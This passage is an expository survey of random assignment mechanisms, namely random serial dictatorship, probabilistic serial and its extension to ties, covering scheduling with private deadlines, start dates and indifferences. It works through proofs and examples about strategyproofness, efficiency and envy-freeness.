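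Both gains vanish as the number of agents grows. The four-agent example suggests why. RSD does worse because the number of slots the agents need varies from draw to draw. Sometimes two are enough, but in one of the 24 orders they need four. With many agents, the share of each deadline group that has a slot by a given time hardly varies between draws, so RSD rarely leaves a slot idle in one draw that agents would have needed in another. Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, later proved a convergence result for arbitrary strict rankings as the number of copies of each type of object goes to infinity.

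### Asking how strongly agents prefer the early slots

PS is the best that a manager can do with deadlines alone, but deadlines don't show how much more an agent values one object than another. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example from the previous section, all three agents value only the first two objects. They all have deadline 2, so PS gives them equal chances, although another assignment would raise everyone's expected utility. A mechanism based on reported utilities could find this improvement. Could it also be strategyproof and fair?

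Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved a stronger form of a conjecture David Gale made in 1987. With three or more agents, no mechanism based on reported utilities is strategyproof, ex ante efficient and symmetric. Here, strategyproof means that no agent can raise their expected utility by lying, and symmetric means that agents who report the same utility function get the same expected utility.

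*Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems* (Anno 2024) gives a short proof that is easy to follow with three agents and three objects, a, b and c. Suppose a mechanism has the three properties, and write each lottery as the chances of getting a, b and c.

First let all three agents value a at 1 and the other objects at 0. By symmetry, each has a 1/3 chance of a. Now let agent 2 value b slightly, while the others still value it at 0. Agent 2's chance of a must stay at 1/3, because if it rose, an agent who cared only about a would pretend to like b, and if it fell, an agent who liked b only very slightly would hide it. Efficiency then requires that agent 2 get b with the remaining probability, giving (1/3, 2/3, 0). In the same way, if agent 3 values c slightly, agent 3 gets (1/3, 0, 2/3). That leaves (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for agent 1, who still cares only about a.

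Next let agent 1 value b at 0.2, and let agent 2 value it at 0.1. Neither can have more than a 1/3 chance of a, since an agent who cared only about a would then gain by copying their report. Agent 2 could get (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by claiming to care only about a. Reporting truthfully must be worth at least as much to agent 2, so with at most 1/3 of a, agent 2 needs at least 1/3 of b. If agent 1 held some of both a and c, agents 1 and 2 could trade a for b at a rate that suits both, which would violate ex ante efficiency. So agent 1's lottery contains only a and b, with at least 2/3 of b, which leaves at most 1/3 of b for agent 2. The lotteries must therefore be (1/3, 2/3, 0) for agent 1 and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for agent 2.

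Agent 2 now reports a value of 0.3 for b instead of 0.1. The positions reverse, and agent 2 receives a 2/3 chance of b and the same chance of a as before. Agent 2 gains by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness. Efficiency requires the mechanism to favour whoever values b more, and nothing stops the agents from exaggerating how much they value it.

Anno's proof uses symmetry only for agents who care about a single object, so the theorem still holds if symmetry is replaced with a weaker condition. As a result, no strategyproof and ex ante efficient mechanism can guarantee every agent at least the expected utility of a completely equal lottery.

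Bogomolnaia and Moulin observe that Zhou's argument also applies to the deadline model, so strategyproofness, ex ante efficiency and equal treatment are incompatible there if agents report full utilities. Their positive theorems avoid this conflict because the mechanism uses only ordinal preferences and the efficiency condition is ordinal efficiency, which is weaker than ex ante efficiency.

The question can be narrowed further by removing the deadlines, so that all agents have the same strict ranking and accept every object. RSD and PS then both give everyone an equal chance of each object, and any improvement must come from differences in how strongly agents prefer some objects to others. *Efficient and Strategy-proof Cardinal Rules on a Restricted Domain* (Anno, 2023) studies this case. Its main example involving lotteries is the assignment of places in a priority order, where everyone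 would like to be first but people differ in how much they mind being second. Zhou's theorem does not settle this case for more than three agents, because Zhou allowed agents to rank the objects differently, and the proof just described needs an agent who prefers c to b.

Anno proves that, with three or more agents, no strategyproof and ex ante efficient mechanism gives every agent at least the utility of an equal division, and none is envy-free in expected utility. Any two of strategyproofness, efficiency and fairness in either sense can be achieved together. Giving everyone equal chances regardless of their reports is strategyproof and fair but inefficient. A market in which agents start from equal shares and trade probabilities is efficient and fair, but agents can gain by misreporting.

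Anno also covers divisible goods without a cap on anyone's total, and one example shows the argument for the equal-division guarantee in that setting. Three agents share one unit of each of two goods. All value the first good at 1 and the second at 0.05, so an equal division is worth 0.35 to each. Suppose agent 1's value for the second good rises to 0.07. Efficiency then gives agent 1 all of that good, an extra two thirds of a unit. Strategyproofness limits what agent 1 gives up in return to 0.05 units of the first good per extra unit of the second. Agent 1 therefore keeps 0.3 units of the first good, and the other two get 0.35 units each, which they value at exactly the guaranteed 0.35.

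Now let agent 2's value for the second good rise to 0.06. Agent 1 still values it more and still gets all of it. Agent 2 gets none of it before or after the change, so strategyproofness keeps agent 2's utility at 0.35. An equal division would now be worth 1/3 + 0.02, or about 0.353, so the guarantee fails. With lotteries, an agent's total probability cannot exceed one, so the agent who values the second object most may be unable to take all of it, and the proof needs more steps.

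Anno shows that no strategyproof and ex ante efficient mechanism can be symmetric and also guarantee every agent some fixed positive level of utility. It remains open whether this impossibility holds without the utility guarantee when more than three agents share a strict ranking.

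## One shared ranking with private start dates

Suppose now that owners privately know when their job can begin, instead of when it must end. Every job takes one unit of time, and its owner wants it done as early as possible. All agents still rank the slots in the same order, but they refuse slots at the top of the ranking instead of the bottom. Bogomolnaia shows that RSD, PS and a third rule, taken from queueing theory, are all strategyproof, efficient and envy-free on this domain, whereas first come first served is neither strategyproof nor envy-free.

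An agent whose job is ready at slot R likes R best, then R + 1, R + 2 and so on, and prefers any of these to nothing. Slots before R are useless to that agent, so a chance of getting one counts as a chance of getting nothing. Bogomolnaia also mentions firms that each want the largest government project they can manage, and suppliers of perishable goods who want to deliver as late as possible before an event. The model allows slots of any capacity and jobs done in instalments. In the examples below, each slot holds one job, and an agent's share of a slot is the probability of getting it.

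### Efficient schedules all use the same slots

On this domain, a table is ordinally efficient exactly when no capacity is idle while a job is waiting. If slot k has idle capacity, every job ready by k must be certain to run by k. Otherwise, the job's owner could move some probability to slot k from a later slot, or from getting nothing, without hurting anyone.

This condition determines how much of each slot the jobs use. Let r_k be the number of jobs that become ready at slot k, z_k the slot's capacity and E_k the amount used. Then

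E_k = min{z_k, (r_1 + … + r_k) − (E_1 + … + E_{k−1})},

where the second term is the work waiting at slot k. A server that follows this formula has done as much work by every date as any server could. No other table can therefore dominate the result. If one did, adding up all the agents' running totals would show more work done by some date.

Ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide for the same reason. Every Pareto efficient assignment of whole jobs uses the same slots, so efficient rules differ only in who gets which slot. Any lottery over such assignments also uses those slots and is ordinally efficient. RSD wasted capacity with deadlines because the number of slots in use varied from draw to draw.

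### Five rules for three jobs

Take three slots and three jobs, with A and B ready at slot 1 and C at slot 2. An efficient table uses all three slots. C cannot use slot 1, so equal treatment gives A and B half of it each. They also share equally whatever C leaves of the other two slots. If c is C's chance of slot 2, the full table is

A and B: (1/2, (1 − c)/2, c/2) each; C: (0, c, 1 − c).

Under RSD, C gets slot 2 unless both A and B come before it in the random order, so c = 2/3.

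Under PS, A and B eat slot 1 until time 1/2, while C eats half of slot 2. All three then share the other half of slot 2, which adds 1/6 to C's share and again gives c = 2/3. They then split slot 3 equally.

The uniform rule divides each slot equally among the jobs that are ready and still need time, but gives no job more than it needs. A and B share slot 1, all three share slot 2, and c = 1/3. In slot 3, A and B each take the 1/6 they still need and C takes 2/3. PS can also allocate one slot at a time, but it first serves the jobs that still need the most time until the remaining needs are equal. At slot 2, C needs a full unit while A and B need half a unit each, so C gets the first half of the slot alone.

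First come first served gives absolute priority to jobs that were ready earlier, and first come last served gives it to jobs that became ready later. Both break ties at random. C therefore never gets slot 2 under first come first served and always gets it under first come last served.

| Rule | A and B, each: slots 1, 2, 3 | C: slots 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First come first served | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
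| Uniform | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| RSD and PS | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| First come last served | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |

The uniform rule differs from holding a new raffle for each slot among the jobs still waiting. There, C would compete only with the loser of the draw for slot 1, so c would be 1/2.

### Why the first-come rules fail

Under first come first served, C is certain to get slot 3. If C's owner claims that C is ready at slot 1, all three jobs tie and C gets each slot with probability 1/3, including slot 1, which it cannot use. If the owner values slot 2 at 10 and slot 3 at 1, the lie raises expected utility from 1 to 11/3. Under truthful reports, C's owner also envies A's owner, because A has a 1/2 chance of slot 2.

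The lie is risky because C may end up with the useless slot. Both first-come rules are weakly strategyproof with random tie-breaking, as Bogomolnaia notes, but not with a fixed tie-breaking order. If ties go to A, then C, then B, the same lie is certain to move C from slot 3 to slot 2.

First come last served rewards the opposite lie, claiming that a job is ready later than it is. If all three jobs are ready at slot 1, each gets every slot with probability 1/3. If one owner instead claims that their job is ready only at slot 2, it gets slot 2 for certain. The owner gives up a 1/3 chance of slot 1 but raises the chance of getting one of the first two slots from 2/3 to 1. The mechanism can also cause envy. When C is ready at slot 2, A gets slot 1 or slot 3 with probability 1/2 each, and A's owner would prefer C's guaranteed slot 2 if slot 3 is much worse than the other two.

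American air traffic control ran into the first of these problems. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reassigns landing slots when bad weather reduces an airport's capacity. An airline wants each flight to land as early as possible, but a flight cannot use a slot before it can arrive. The FAA's old procedure, Grover–Jack, prioritized flights by the feasible departure times that airlines reported. If an airline reported a mechanical delay, the flight was likely to be delayed further, which the industry called the "double penalty". Airlines therefore did not report delays, just as C gains by claiming to be ready early. The FAA then switched to rationing slots in the order of the original schedule, which an airline's report cannot change.

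Landing slots also show a limit of the one-job model, because an airline has many flights and may accept a later slot for one to get an earlier slot for another. Schummer and Abizada (2017) show in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* that if no airline may end up worse off than under its initial schedule, Pareto efficiency conflicts with the incentive to report delays honestly. The positive results below therefore apply to owners with a single job each.

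### Why RSD, PS and the uniform rule pass

RSD is strategyproof here, as on any domain without ties. Showing that it is envy-free takes more work than it did with deadlines. As before, we compare any order in which agent i precedes agent j with the same order after i and j are swapped. Whichever of them goes first chooses from the same free slots in both orders, so i likes the slot it gets when going first at least as much as the slot j gets when going first.

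The agent who goes second is harder to compare, because the agents between i and j may choose differently in the two orders. By efficiency, a given group of agents uses the same slots in total whatever order they choose in, so we can move the first of the pair to just before the second without changing what the second receives. Now i and j choose one after the other from the same free slots. If they want the same slot, whoever goes second gets the next free one, which is the same in both orders. If they want different slots, each gets their own choice in either order, and i does not prefer j's. In both cases, i likes the slot i gets going second at least as much as the slot j gets going second.

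PS is envy-free by the general argument in the first section. To see that it is strategyproof, let T_k be the time at which slot k runs out. An agent ready at R eats only from slots R to k until all of them have run out, so its chance of getting slot k or an earlier usable one is the largest of T_R, …, T_k, or one if that is smaller. Bogomolnaia gives a formula for these times:

T_k is the smallest value, over all j ≤ k, of (capacity of slots j to k) ÷ (number of jobs that become ready from j to k).

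Each of these ratios is at least T_k, because the jobs that become ready from j to k eat only from slots j to k until slot k runs out. The ratio equals T_k when j is the earliest ready date among the jobs that eat from slot k. In the example, T_2 is the smaller of 2/3 and 1/1, which is 2/3.

An agent who reports a start date later than the true one gives up the slots in between. The later report also raises the number of jobs in some of the ratios for later slots and lowers it in none, so those slots run out no later than before. The agent therefore gains nothing at any slot.

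An agent who reports a date that is too early wastes time on useless slots. If C claims to be ready at slot 1, slot 2 still runs out at time 2/3, but C has spent the first third of the time on slot 1. Its chance of slot 2 falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In general, the useful slots may last a little longer when an agent arrives at them late, but the extra time never exceeds the time the agent wasted. Eating from the early slots also pushes other agents on to later slots sooner, which hurts the agent further.

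The uniform rule is envy-free because, once agent i is ready, nobody receives more of any slot than i does until i has everything it needs. Bogomolnaia calls its strategyproofness easy to see and gives no proof, but one can argue as follows. Suppose that by reporting a late date an agent receives more in total by some slot than it would under an honest report, and let k be the first such slot. Since the agent had not received more before k, the equal shares handed out from any intermediate slot through k must add up to more than under an honest report. The other waiting agents receive these larger shares too, so by slot k none of them has received less than under an honest report, and the misreporting agent has received more. But under an honest report the agent would still be waiting after slot k, so every slot since its true date would already have been full, and there is no capacity for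 the increase. An early report also fails, because it uses up slots that are worthless to the agent and leaves the others with at least as much work outstanding at the true date.

### Why deadlines leave one mechanism and start dates several

The three-job example shows how much freedom the properties leave. C counts only slots 2 and 3, so it does not envy A as long as its chance of slot 2, c, is at least A's, (1 − c)/2, which requires c ≥ 1/3. A also counts slot 1. Its chance of one of the first two slots is 1 − c/2, and C's is c, so A does not envy C as long as c ≤ 2/3.

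Strategyproofness and equal treatment imply the same bounds. If all three agents report slot 1, equal treatment gives each agent every slot with probability 1/3. C could get this lottery by falsely reporting slot 1, so its chance of slot 2 when it reports truthfully must be at least 1/3. If all three jobs are ready at slot 1, any owner could falsely report slot 2 and get it with probability c. Reporting truthfully gives that owner one of the first two slots with probability 2/3, so c cannot exceed 2/3. The uniform rule gives c = 1/3, RSD and PS give c = 2/3, and both first-come rules fall outside the range.

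With deadlines, all agents start counting at slot 1, so the corresponding bounds coincide and PS is the only mechanism left, as Bogomolnaia and Moulin found. With start dates, A counts slot 1 but C does not, so the two comparisons use different totals and leave a gap between the bounds.

There are infinitely many suitable mechanisms. For example, a manager could toss a coin before seeing the reports to choose between RSD and the uniform rule. The result is strategyproof and envy-free because both rules are, and it is efficient because on this domain any average of efficient tables is efficient. With deadlines, averaging efficient tables can produce an ordinally inefficient one, as happens in RSD.

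### What could decide among them

RSD and PS agree in the three-job example but not always. Add a fourth slot and a job D that is ready at slot 2, like C:

| Rule | A and B, each: slots 1–4 | C and D, each: slots 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 1/2, 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 | 0, 5/12, 1/3, 1/4 |
| PS | 1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Uniform | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

A and B do better under RSD than under PS, and C and D do worse. All three tables are efficient, so none can dominate another. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much a longer wait should count in a job's favour.

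Every efficient schedule has the same average delay, so the average cannot be used to choose between the rules, but the spread of delays varies. According to *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time* (2011), Kingman had shown that first come first served minimizes the variance of waiting times in a queue, and the paper adds that last come first served maximizes it. In the three-job example, the waits always add up to two slots, and the expected sum of their squares is 2 + 2c. This sum is 2 for first come first served, 8/3 for the uniform rule, 10/3 for RSD and PS, and 4 for first come last served. Among the rules with c in the permitted range, the uniform rule is the closest to first come first served.

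The difference can be much larger for the longest possible delay. Bogomolnaia considers n jobs, two of them ready at slot 1 and one more at each slot from 2 to n − 1. Under first come first served, no job waits more than one slot. Under RSD and PS, each of the first two jobs has a 1/n chance of waiting until slot n. Under the uniform rule, no job waits more than two slots, however large n is. Each of the first two jobs gets slots 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and each later job finishes within the first three slots it can use.

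Another possible criterion is consistency, which requires that if one agent leaves with its shares, rerunning the rule on the remaining agents and capacity gives them the same shares as before. PS and the uniform rule are consistent, but RSD is not. In the three-job example, if B leaves with (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), rerunning RSD gives C a 7/12 chance of slot 2 instead of 2/3. Consistency matters if people divide time on a machine and some settle their shares before others.

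None of the three rules needs a forecast of later arrivals to divide a slot, but RSD is the easiest to run. Each job gets a random number when it becomes ready, and at every slot the waiting job with the lowest number goes next. A manager who can work with tables of probabilities and wants to prevent very long waits has good reason to choose the uniform rule instead.

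## One shared ranking with ties: why envy-freeness fails

PS is the only suitable mechanism when deadlines are private, and several mechanisms are suitable when start dates are private. None is suitable if agents who share a ranking may also be indifferent between neighbouring objects. Sethuraman and Ye proved that with three or more agents, no mechanism on this domain is ex post efficient, envy-free and even weakly strategyproof. Their proof compares two profiles that differ in one agent's report. That agent has a 3/4 chance of getting an object it wants if it reports truthfully and a 5/6 chance if it lies.

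### Jobs that do not mind a short delay

The objects are again time slots, now labelled a, b, c and so on from earliest to latest, but an owner may not care about a small delay. Suppose a courier collects finished work at noon and at five. An owner who uses this courier is indifferent among the morning slots and among the afternoon slots, but prefers any morning slot to any afternoon slot. An owner with a different courier would divide the sequence at different points. Each owner therefore reports the common sequence divided into blocks of equally good slots, such as "{a b}, c" or "a, {b c}".

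With ties, one lottery dominates another for an agent if its running totals are at least as high at the end of each block. How a lottery divides the chances within a block doesn't matter to this agent, but it may matter a lot to the others.

### Extending PS to ties

PS has each agent eat their best remaining object, but it does not specify what an agent should eat when two objects tie for best. Suppose there are two agents and two objects, agent 1 prefers a to b, and agent 2 is indifferent. If both start on a, each ends up with half of a and half of b. This is inefficient, because agent 2 could have eaten b from the start and left all of a for agent 1. In other profiles, an indifferent agent should eat only a, or some of each. Katta and Sethuraman point out that no simple rule for what such an agent eats covers all cases.

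They solved the problem by looking at groups of agents instead. If three agents have only two favourite objects among them, their chances of getting a favourite cannot add up to more than two, so the three can have at most 2/3 each. The extended PS mechanism (EPS) looks for the group with the tightest limit of this kind, serves it and repeats:

1. Each agent points to all their favourite objects among those that remain. Every agent has a claim on these objects, which starts at zero.
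2. All claims grow at the same speed until some group's claims add up to the number of objects that its members point to. If several groups reach this limit together, take the largest.
3. Each member of the group receives the amount of their claim from these objects, which then leave the problem. The members' claims return to zero.
4. All other agents keep their claims, which now apply to whichever of their favourites are left. Return to step 1.

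In the first round, the claims stop growing at the smallest value of

(number of objects the group points to) ÷ (number of agents in the group),

taken over all groups. In later rounds, the claims that members already hold are subtracted from the numerator. Without ties, the group consists of the agents who are eating the object that runs out next, and EPS is the same as PS.

Suppose agent 1 reports a, b, c, agent 2 reports a, {b c} and agent 3 reports {a b}, c. In the first round, agents 1 and 2 both point only to a, so they can have at most 1/2 each. All three agents together point to two objects, which would allow 2/3 each. Agents 1 and 2 are therefore the bottleneck and get half of a each. Agent 3 keeps a claim of 1/2, which now applies to b alone. In the second round, agents 1 and 3 both point only to b. Agent 3 already has a claim to half of b, so their claims can grow by 1/4 each.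 Agent 1 gets 1/4 of b and agent 3 gets 3/4, while agent 2, who points to both b and c, gains a claim of 1/4. Only c remains in the third round. Agent 2 already has a claim to 1/4 of it, so c runs out when all three claims have grown by 1/4. The final lotteries, in the order a, b, c, are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4).

Checking every group would take too long when there are many agents, so Katta and Sethuraman find the bottleneck by modelling the claims as flow through a network. The flow runs from a source to the agents, from each agent to their favourite objects, and from each object to a sink, with at most one unit leaving each object. It grows with the claims until the links from some group's favourite objects to the sink are full. Standard network flow algorithms find this point quickly.

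EPS is ordinally efficient and envy-free, and the earlier proofs for PS need only small changes. In the efficiency proof, an object that an agent strictly prefers to the one it gives up must have left the problem earlier, though one it likes equally may have left at the same time. A chain of trades that helps anyone includes at least one strict preference, so the chain still cannot return to its starting point. The envy-freeness proof carries over with growing claims in place of eating.

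### Extending RSD to ties

Ties can also make RSD inefficient. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 2, who is indifferent between the objects, comes first and picks a. Agent 1 is then left with b, although agent 2 would have been just as happy with b. *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) describes the standard solution, in which each agent narrows down the possible assignments instead of picking an object. The procedure starts with all assignments. The first agent in the random order keeps only those that give them one of their favourite objects. The second agent keeps the ones they like best among these, and so on down the order. If several assignments remain at the end, every agent is indifferent between them, and the manager can choose any.

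This version is still strategyproof, because later agents can only choose among assignments that each earlier agent considers equally good. The result is also ex post efficient. If another assignment made some agents better off and none worse off, it would still have been available when the first of those agents took a turn, and that agent would have ruled out the final assignment.

A manager can run RSD without listing all the assignments. They only need to record the quality of object promised to each agent so far and, before promising more, check that some assignment can keep all the promises. Finding the exact probabilities is much harder. Aziz, Brandt and Brill proved that computing an agent's chance of getting a given object under RSD is #P-complete even without ties, which is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists. With many agents, a manager may therefore be unable to tell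 an agent their odds under RSD, whereas EPS produces the odds directly.

### Efficiency and envy-freeness no longer determine the table

For any profile of deadlines, only the PS table is both ordinally efficient and envy-free. Sethuraman and Ye show with four agents that ties destroy this uniqueness. Agents 1 and 2 report a, {b c}, d, and agents 3 and 4 report {a b}, c, d. Every table of the following form, with x anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2, has both properties:

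| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2, each | x | 0 | 3/4 − x | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4, each | 1/2 − x | 1/2 | x − 1/4 | 1/4 |

EPS chooses x = 1/2. All four agents are in the first bottleneck group, since together they point to two objects. Agents 1 and 2 want only a, so agents 3 and 4 have to take b.

The other tables are efficient too. Agents 1 and 2 judge a lottery by their chance of a and their chance of avoiding d. Agents 3 and 4 judge it by their chance of a or b and their chance of avoiding d. For nobody to lose, agents 1 and 2 must each keep at least x of a, and agents 3 and 4 must each keep at least 1 − x of a and b combined. These amounts add up to two, the total supply of a and b. The chances of avoiding d already add up to three, the most possible. So nobody can gain unless somebody loses.

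Agents 1 and 2 don't envy the others as long as x is at least 1/2 − x, which gives the lower limit of 1/4. Agents 3 and 4 don't envy agents 1 and 2 as long as 1 − x is at least x, which gives the upper limit of 1/2. With deadlines, any two agents who accept a slot must have equal chances of it, because both consider each slot separately. Here agents 3 and 4 don't consider a separately, so they don't mind if agents 1 and 2 get more of it. Agents 1 and 2 want x to be as large as possible, while agents 3 and 4 want it as small as possible.

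Unlike with start dates, this freedom does not make it possible for a mechanism to be strategyproof as well. At some profiles the properties still allow only one table, and two such profiles are enough to rule out every mechanism.

### The proof for three agents

Let agent 1 report a, b, c and agent 2 report a, {b c} throughout. Agent 3 is indifferent between a and b and likes c least, but may report either the true ranking {a b}, c or the strict ranking a, b, c. Consider any mechanism that is ex post efficient and envy-free.

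Suppose first that agent 3 reports a, b, c.

- All three agents like a best, with no tie. If one of them had a smaller chance of a than another, it would envy that agent, so each must get a with probability 1/3.
- Agent 2 can never get b in a Pareto efficient assignment. If it did, agent 1 or agent 3 would have c and would rather have b, and agent 2 would not mind swapping. Agent 2's lottery must therefore be (1/3, 0, 2/3).
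- Agents 1 and 3 report the same ranking, so their lotteries must be identical. They share b equally, which gives each of them (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

Now suppose that agent 3 truthfully reports {a b}, c.

- Agent 3 can never get a in a Pareto efficient assignment. Whoever had b would prefer a, since agents 1 and 2 both like a best, and agent 3 would not mind swapping.
- Agents 1 and 2 therefore share a. Both like it best, so neither can have more of it than the other, and each gets 1/2.
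- Agent 2 still cannot get b. Whoever had c would prefer b, and agent 2 would not mind swapping. Its lottery must be (1/2, 0, 1/2).
- Agents 1 and 3 both care about their total chance of getting a or b. If one had a higher total, the other would envy it, so the totals are equal, and so are their chances of c. Half of c is left for the two of them, so each gets c with probability 1/4. This gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for agent 1 and (0, 3/4, 1/4) for agent 3.

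| | Agent 3 reports a, b, c: a | b | c | Agent 3 reports {a b}, c: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Agent 3 has a 3/4 chance of getting a or b if it reports truthfully and a 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 chance if it pretends to prefer a. Only this chance matters to the agent, so the lottery it gets by lying strictly dominates the truthful one, and the mechanism is not even weakly strategyproof.

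The lie works because agent 3 is worse off if it admits that b is just as good as a. Efficiency then requires its 1/3 share of a to go to agents 1 and 2, who get an extra 1/6 each. For agent 2, this replaces 1/6 of c that it would otherwise have taken. Envy-freeness requires agents 1 and 3 to split that share of c equally, so each becomes 1/12 more likely to get c. Agent 1 gets a better chance of a in return, but agent 3 gets nothing.

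The result extends to more than three agents. Let agents 1 to 3 rank the first three objects as before and all later ones strictly below them, in the common order. For every i from 4 to n, let agent i be indifferent between the first i objects and rank the rest strictly. In an efficient assignment, agent n must get the last object. Every other agent considers it strictly the worst, so any of them who held it would gain by swapping with agent n, who is indifferent between all the objects. We set agent n and the last object aside and repeat the argument for agent n − 1, and so on down to agent 4. The first three agents are left with the first three objects, and agent 3 has the same profitable lie. With two agents, RSD has all the properties. It gives a to whichever agent strictly prefers it, and tosses a coin if both do.

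### Why a tie makes the lie safe

PS is envy-free, ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof when all rankings are strict, so Sethuraman and Ye's theorem cannot hold on the strict domain. A strict profile close to theirs shows why the tie matters. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks a, c, b and agent 3 ranks b, a, c. The PS table for this profile in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* has the same entries that EPS gives when agent 3 truthfully reports the tie. If agent 3 instead reports a, b, c, its chance of getting a or b again rises from 3/4 to 5/6, but its chance of getting b, now its favourite, falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Whether agent 3 benefits depends on how much better b is than a, so the lie does not violate weak strategyproofness. When agent 3 is indifferent between a and b, it loses nothing by getting a instead of b, so the lie makes it better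 off.

Katta and Sethuraman had already used the numbers 5/6 and 3/4 to prove an impossibility on the domain of all weak rankings. Their proof assumes ordinal efficiency and needs an agent who ranks a, c, b. Sethuraman and Ye replaced that agent with one who is indifferent between b and c. This change brings both profiles into the uniform domain, and the proof then needs only ex post efficiency. Another impossibility theorem, in *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014), also combines envy-freeness with ex post efficiency but assumes full strategyproofness.

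On the domain of all weak rankings, an impossibility holds even without an explicit fairness condition. Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2017), in *Incompatibility of efficiency and strategyproofness in the random assignment setting with indifferences*, proved that with three or more agents, no ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof mechanism agrees with PS at every strict profile. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c and agent 2 ranks a, c, b. PS gives agent 3 the lottery (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) over a, b, c if it ranks a, b, c, and (0, 3/4, 1/4) if it ranks b, c, a. If agent 3 instead reports {a b}, c, efficiency rules out giving it a. An agent who really has this tie could get a or b with probability 5/6 by reporting a, b, c, so weak strategyproofness requires that the tied report give it b with probability at least 5/6. An agent who ranks b, c, a would then gain by reporting the tie, because it would get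 b with probability at least 5/6 instead of 3/4, and otherwise c, its second choice.

That proof does not carry over to the uniform domain, which has no agent who ranks b, c, a. The only strict profile there is the one where everyone reports a, b, c and so on, and both RSD and PS then give every agent an equal chance of each object. RSD therefore agrees with PS at that profile and is also strategyproof, so envy-freeness has to be a separate assumption on the uniform domain. For all weak rankings, Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah left open whether some mechanism that treats all agents alike is both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof. By their theorem, such a mechanism would have to differ from PS at some strict profile.

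Ties are not always harmful. Katta and Sethuraman also studied agents who only divide the objects into acceptable and unacceptable ones and are indifferent among the acceptable ones. In the scheduling model, these agents are job owners who care only about meeting a deadline. EPS is then group strategyproof, efficient and envy-free, and it maximizes the worst-off agent's chance of an acceptable object. Suppose two agents accept only a, and a third accepts a and b. EPS gives the first two half of a each and gives b to the third. If one of the first two pretends to accept b as well, all three agents form a single group, and each gets 2/3 of an object in total. The honest agent who accepts only a takes 2/3 of it, which leaves the liar at most a 1/3 chance of the only object it can use. Agent 3's lie in Sethuraman and Ye's proof would be impossible in this model, because no agent can claim to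 prefer one acceptable object to another.

### What strategyproofness costs

Since RSD is strategyproof and ex post efficient, the theorem implies that it must cause envy somewhere on this domain, although it causes none when agents differ only in their deadlines. When agent 3 reports a, b, c, RSD gives the same table as the proof requires, and no one is envious. When agent 3 truthfully reports {a b}, c, the six orders lead to these assignments:

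| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | b | a | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

For example, agent 3 goes first in the order 3, 1, 2 and keeps all assignments that give it a or b. Agent 1 then keeps the only one of these that gives it a, so agent 3 gets b.

The lotteries over (a, b, c) are (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) for agent 1, (1/2, 0, 1/2) for agent 2 and (0, 5/6, 1/6) for agent 3. Agent 3 still has a 5/6 chance of getting a or b, so it loses nothing by reporting truthfully. Agent 1's chance is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If agent 1 values a at 1 and c at 0, it prefers agent 3's lottery whenever it values b at more than 3/4.

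EPS and RSD mix the same three assignments at this profile, and both give a to agent 1 half the time. They differ when agent 2 gets a and agents 1 and 3 both want b. EPS then gives b to each of them equally often, while RSD gives it to agent 3 twice as often as to agent 1. Under RSD, agent 2 gets a only when agent 2 comes before agent 1 in the order, and in two of the three such orders agent 3 also comes before agent 1 and takes b. As a result, agents 1 and 3 get c with probabilities 1/3 and 1/6 under RSD, compared with 1/4 each under EPS.

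No other strategyproof mechanism can avoid the envy if it is ex post efficient and gives the same table as RSD when agent 3 reports a, b, c. Strategyproofness fixes agent 3's chance of getting a or b at 5/6 when it reports the tie. If the chance were lower, an agent with the tie would gain by reporting a, b, c, and if it were higher, an agent with the strict ranking would gain by reporting the tie. Efficiency requires all of this chance to be for b, which leaves 1/6 of b for agent 1. Let p be agent 1's chance of a. Agent 1 avoids envying agent 3 only if p + 1/6 is at least 5/6, so p must be at least 2/3. Agent 2 gets the remaining 1 − p of a, so it avoids envying agent 1 only if p is at most 1/2. The manager can choose p to satisfy either agent, but not both.

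Giving up efficiency avoids the dilemma. Giving everyone the same chances, whatever they report, is strategyproof and envy-free, but it sometimes assigns b to agent 2 and c to an agent who prefers b. Basteck and Ehlers, in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, look for less wasteful mechanisms that keep these two properties. A manager who wants to keep strategyproofness and efficiency must weaken envy-freeness instead. If ex post efficiency is enough, RSD meets both requirements and also satisfies equal treatment of equals.

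## One shared ranking with ties: the impossibility under equal treatment

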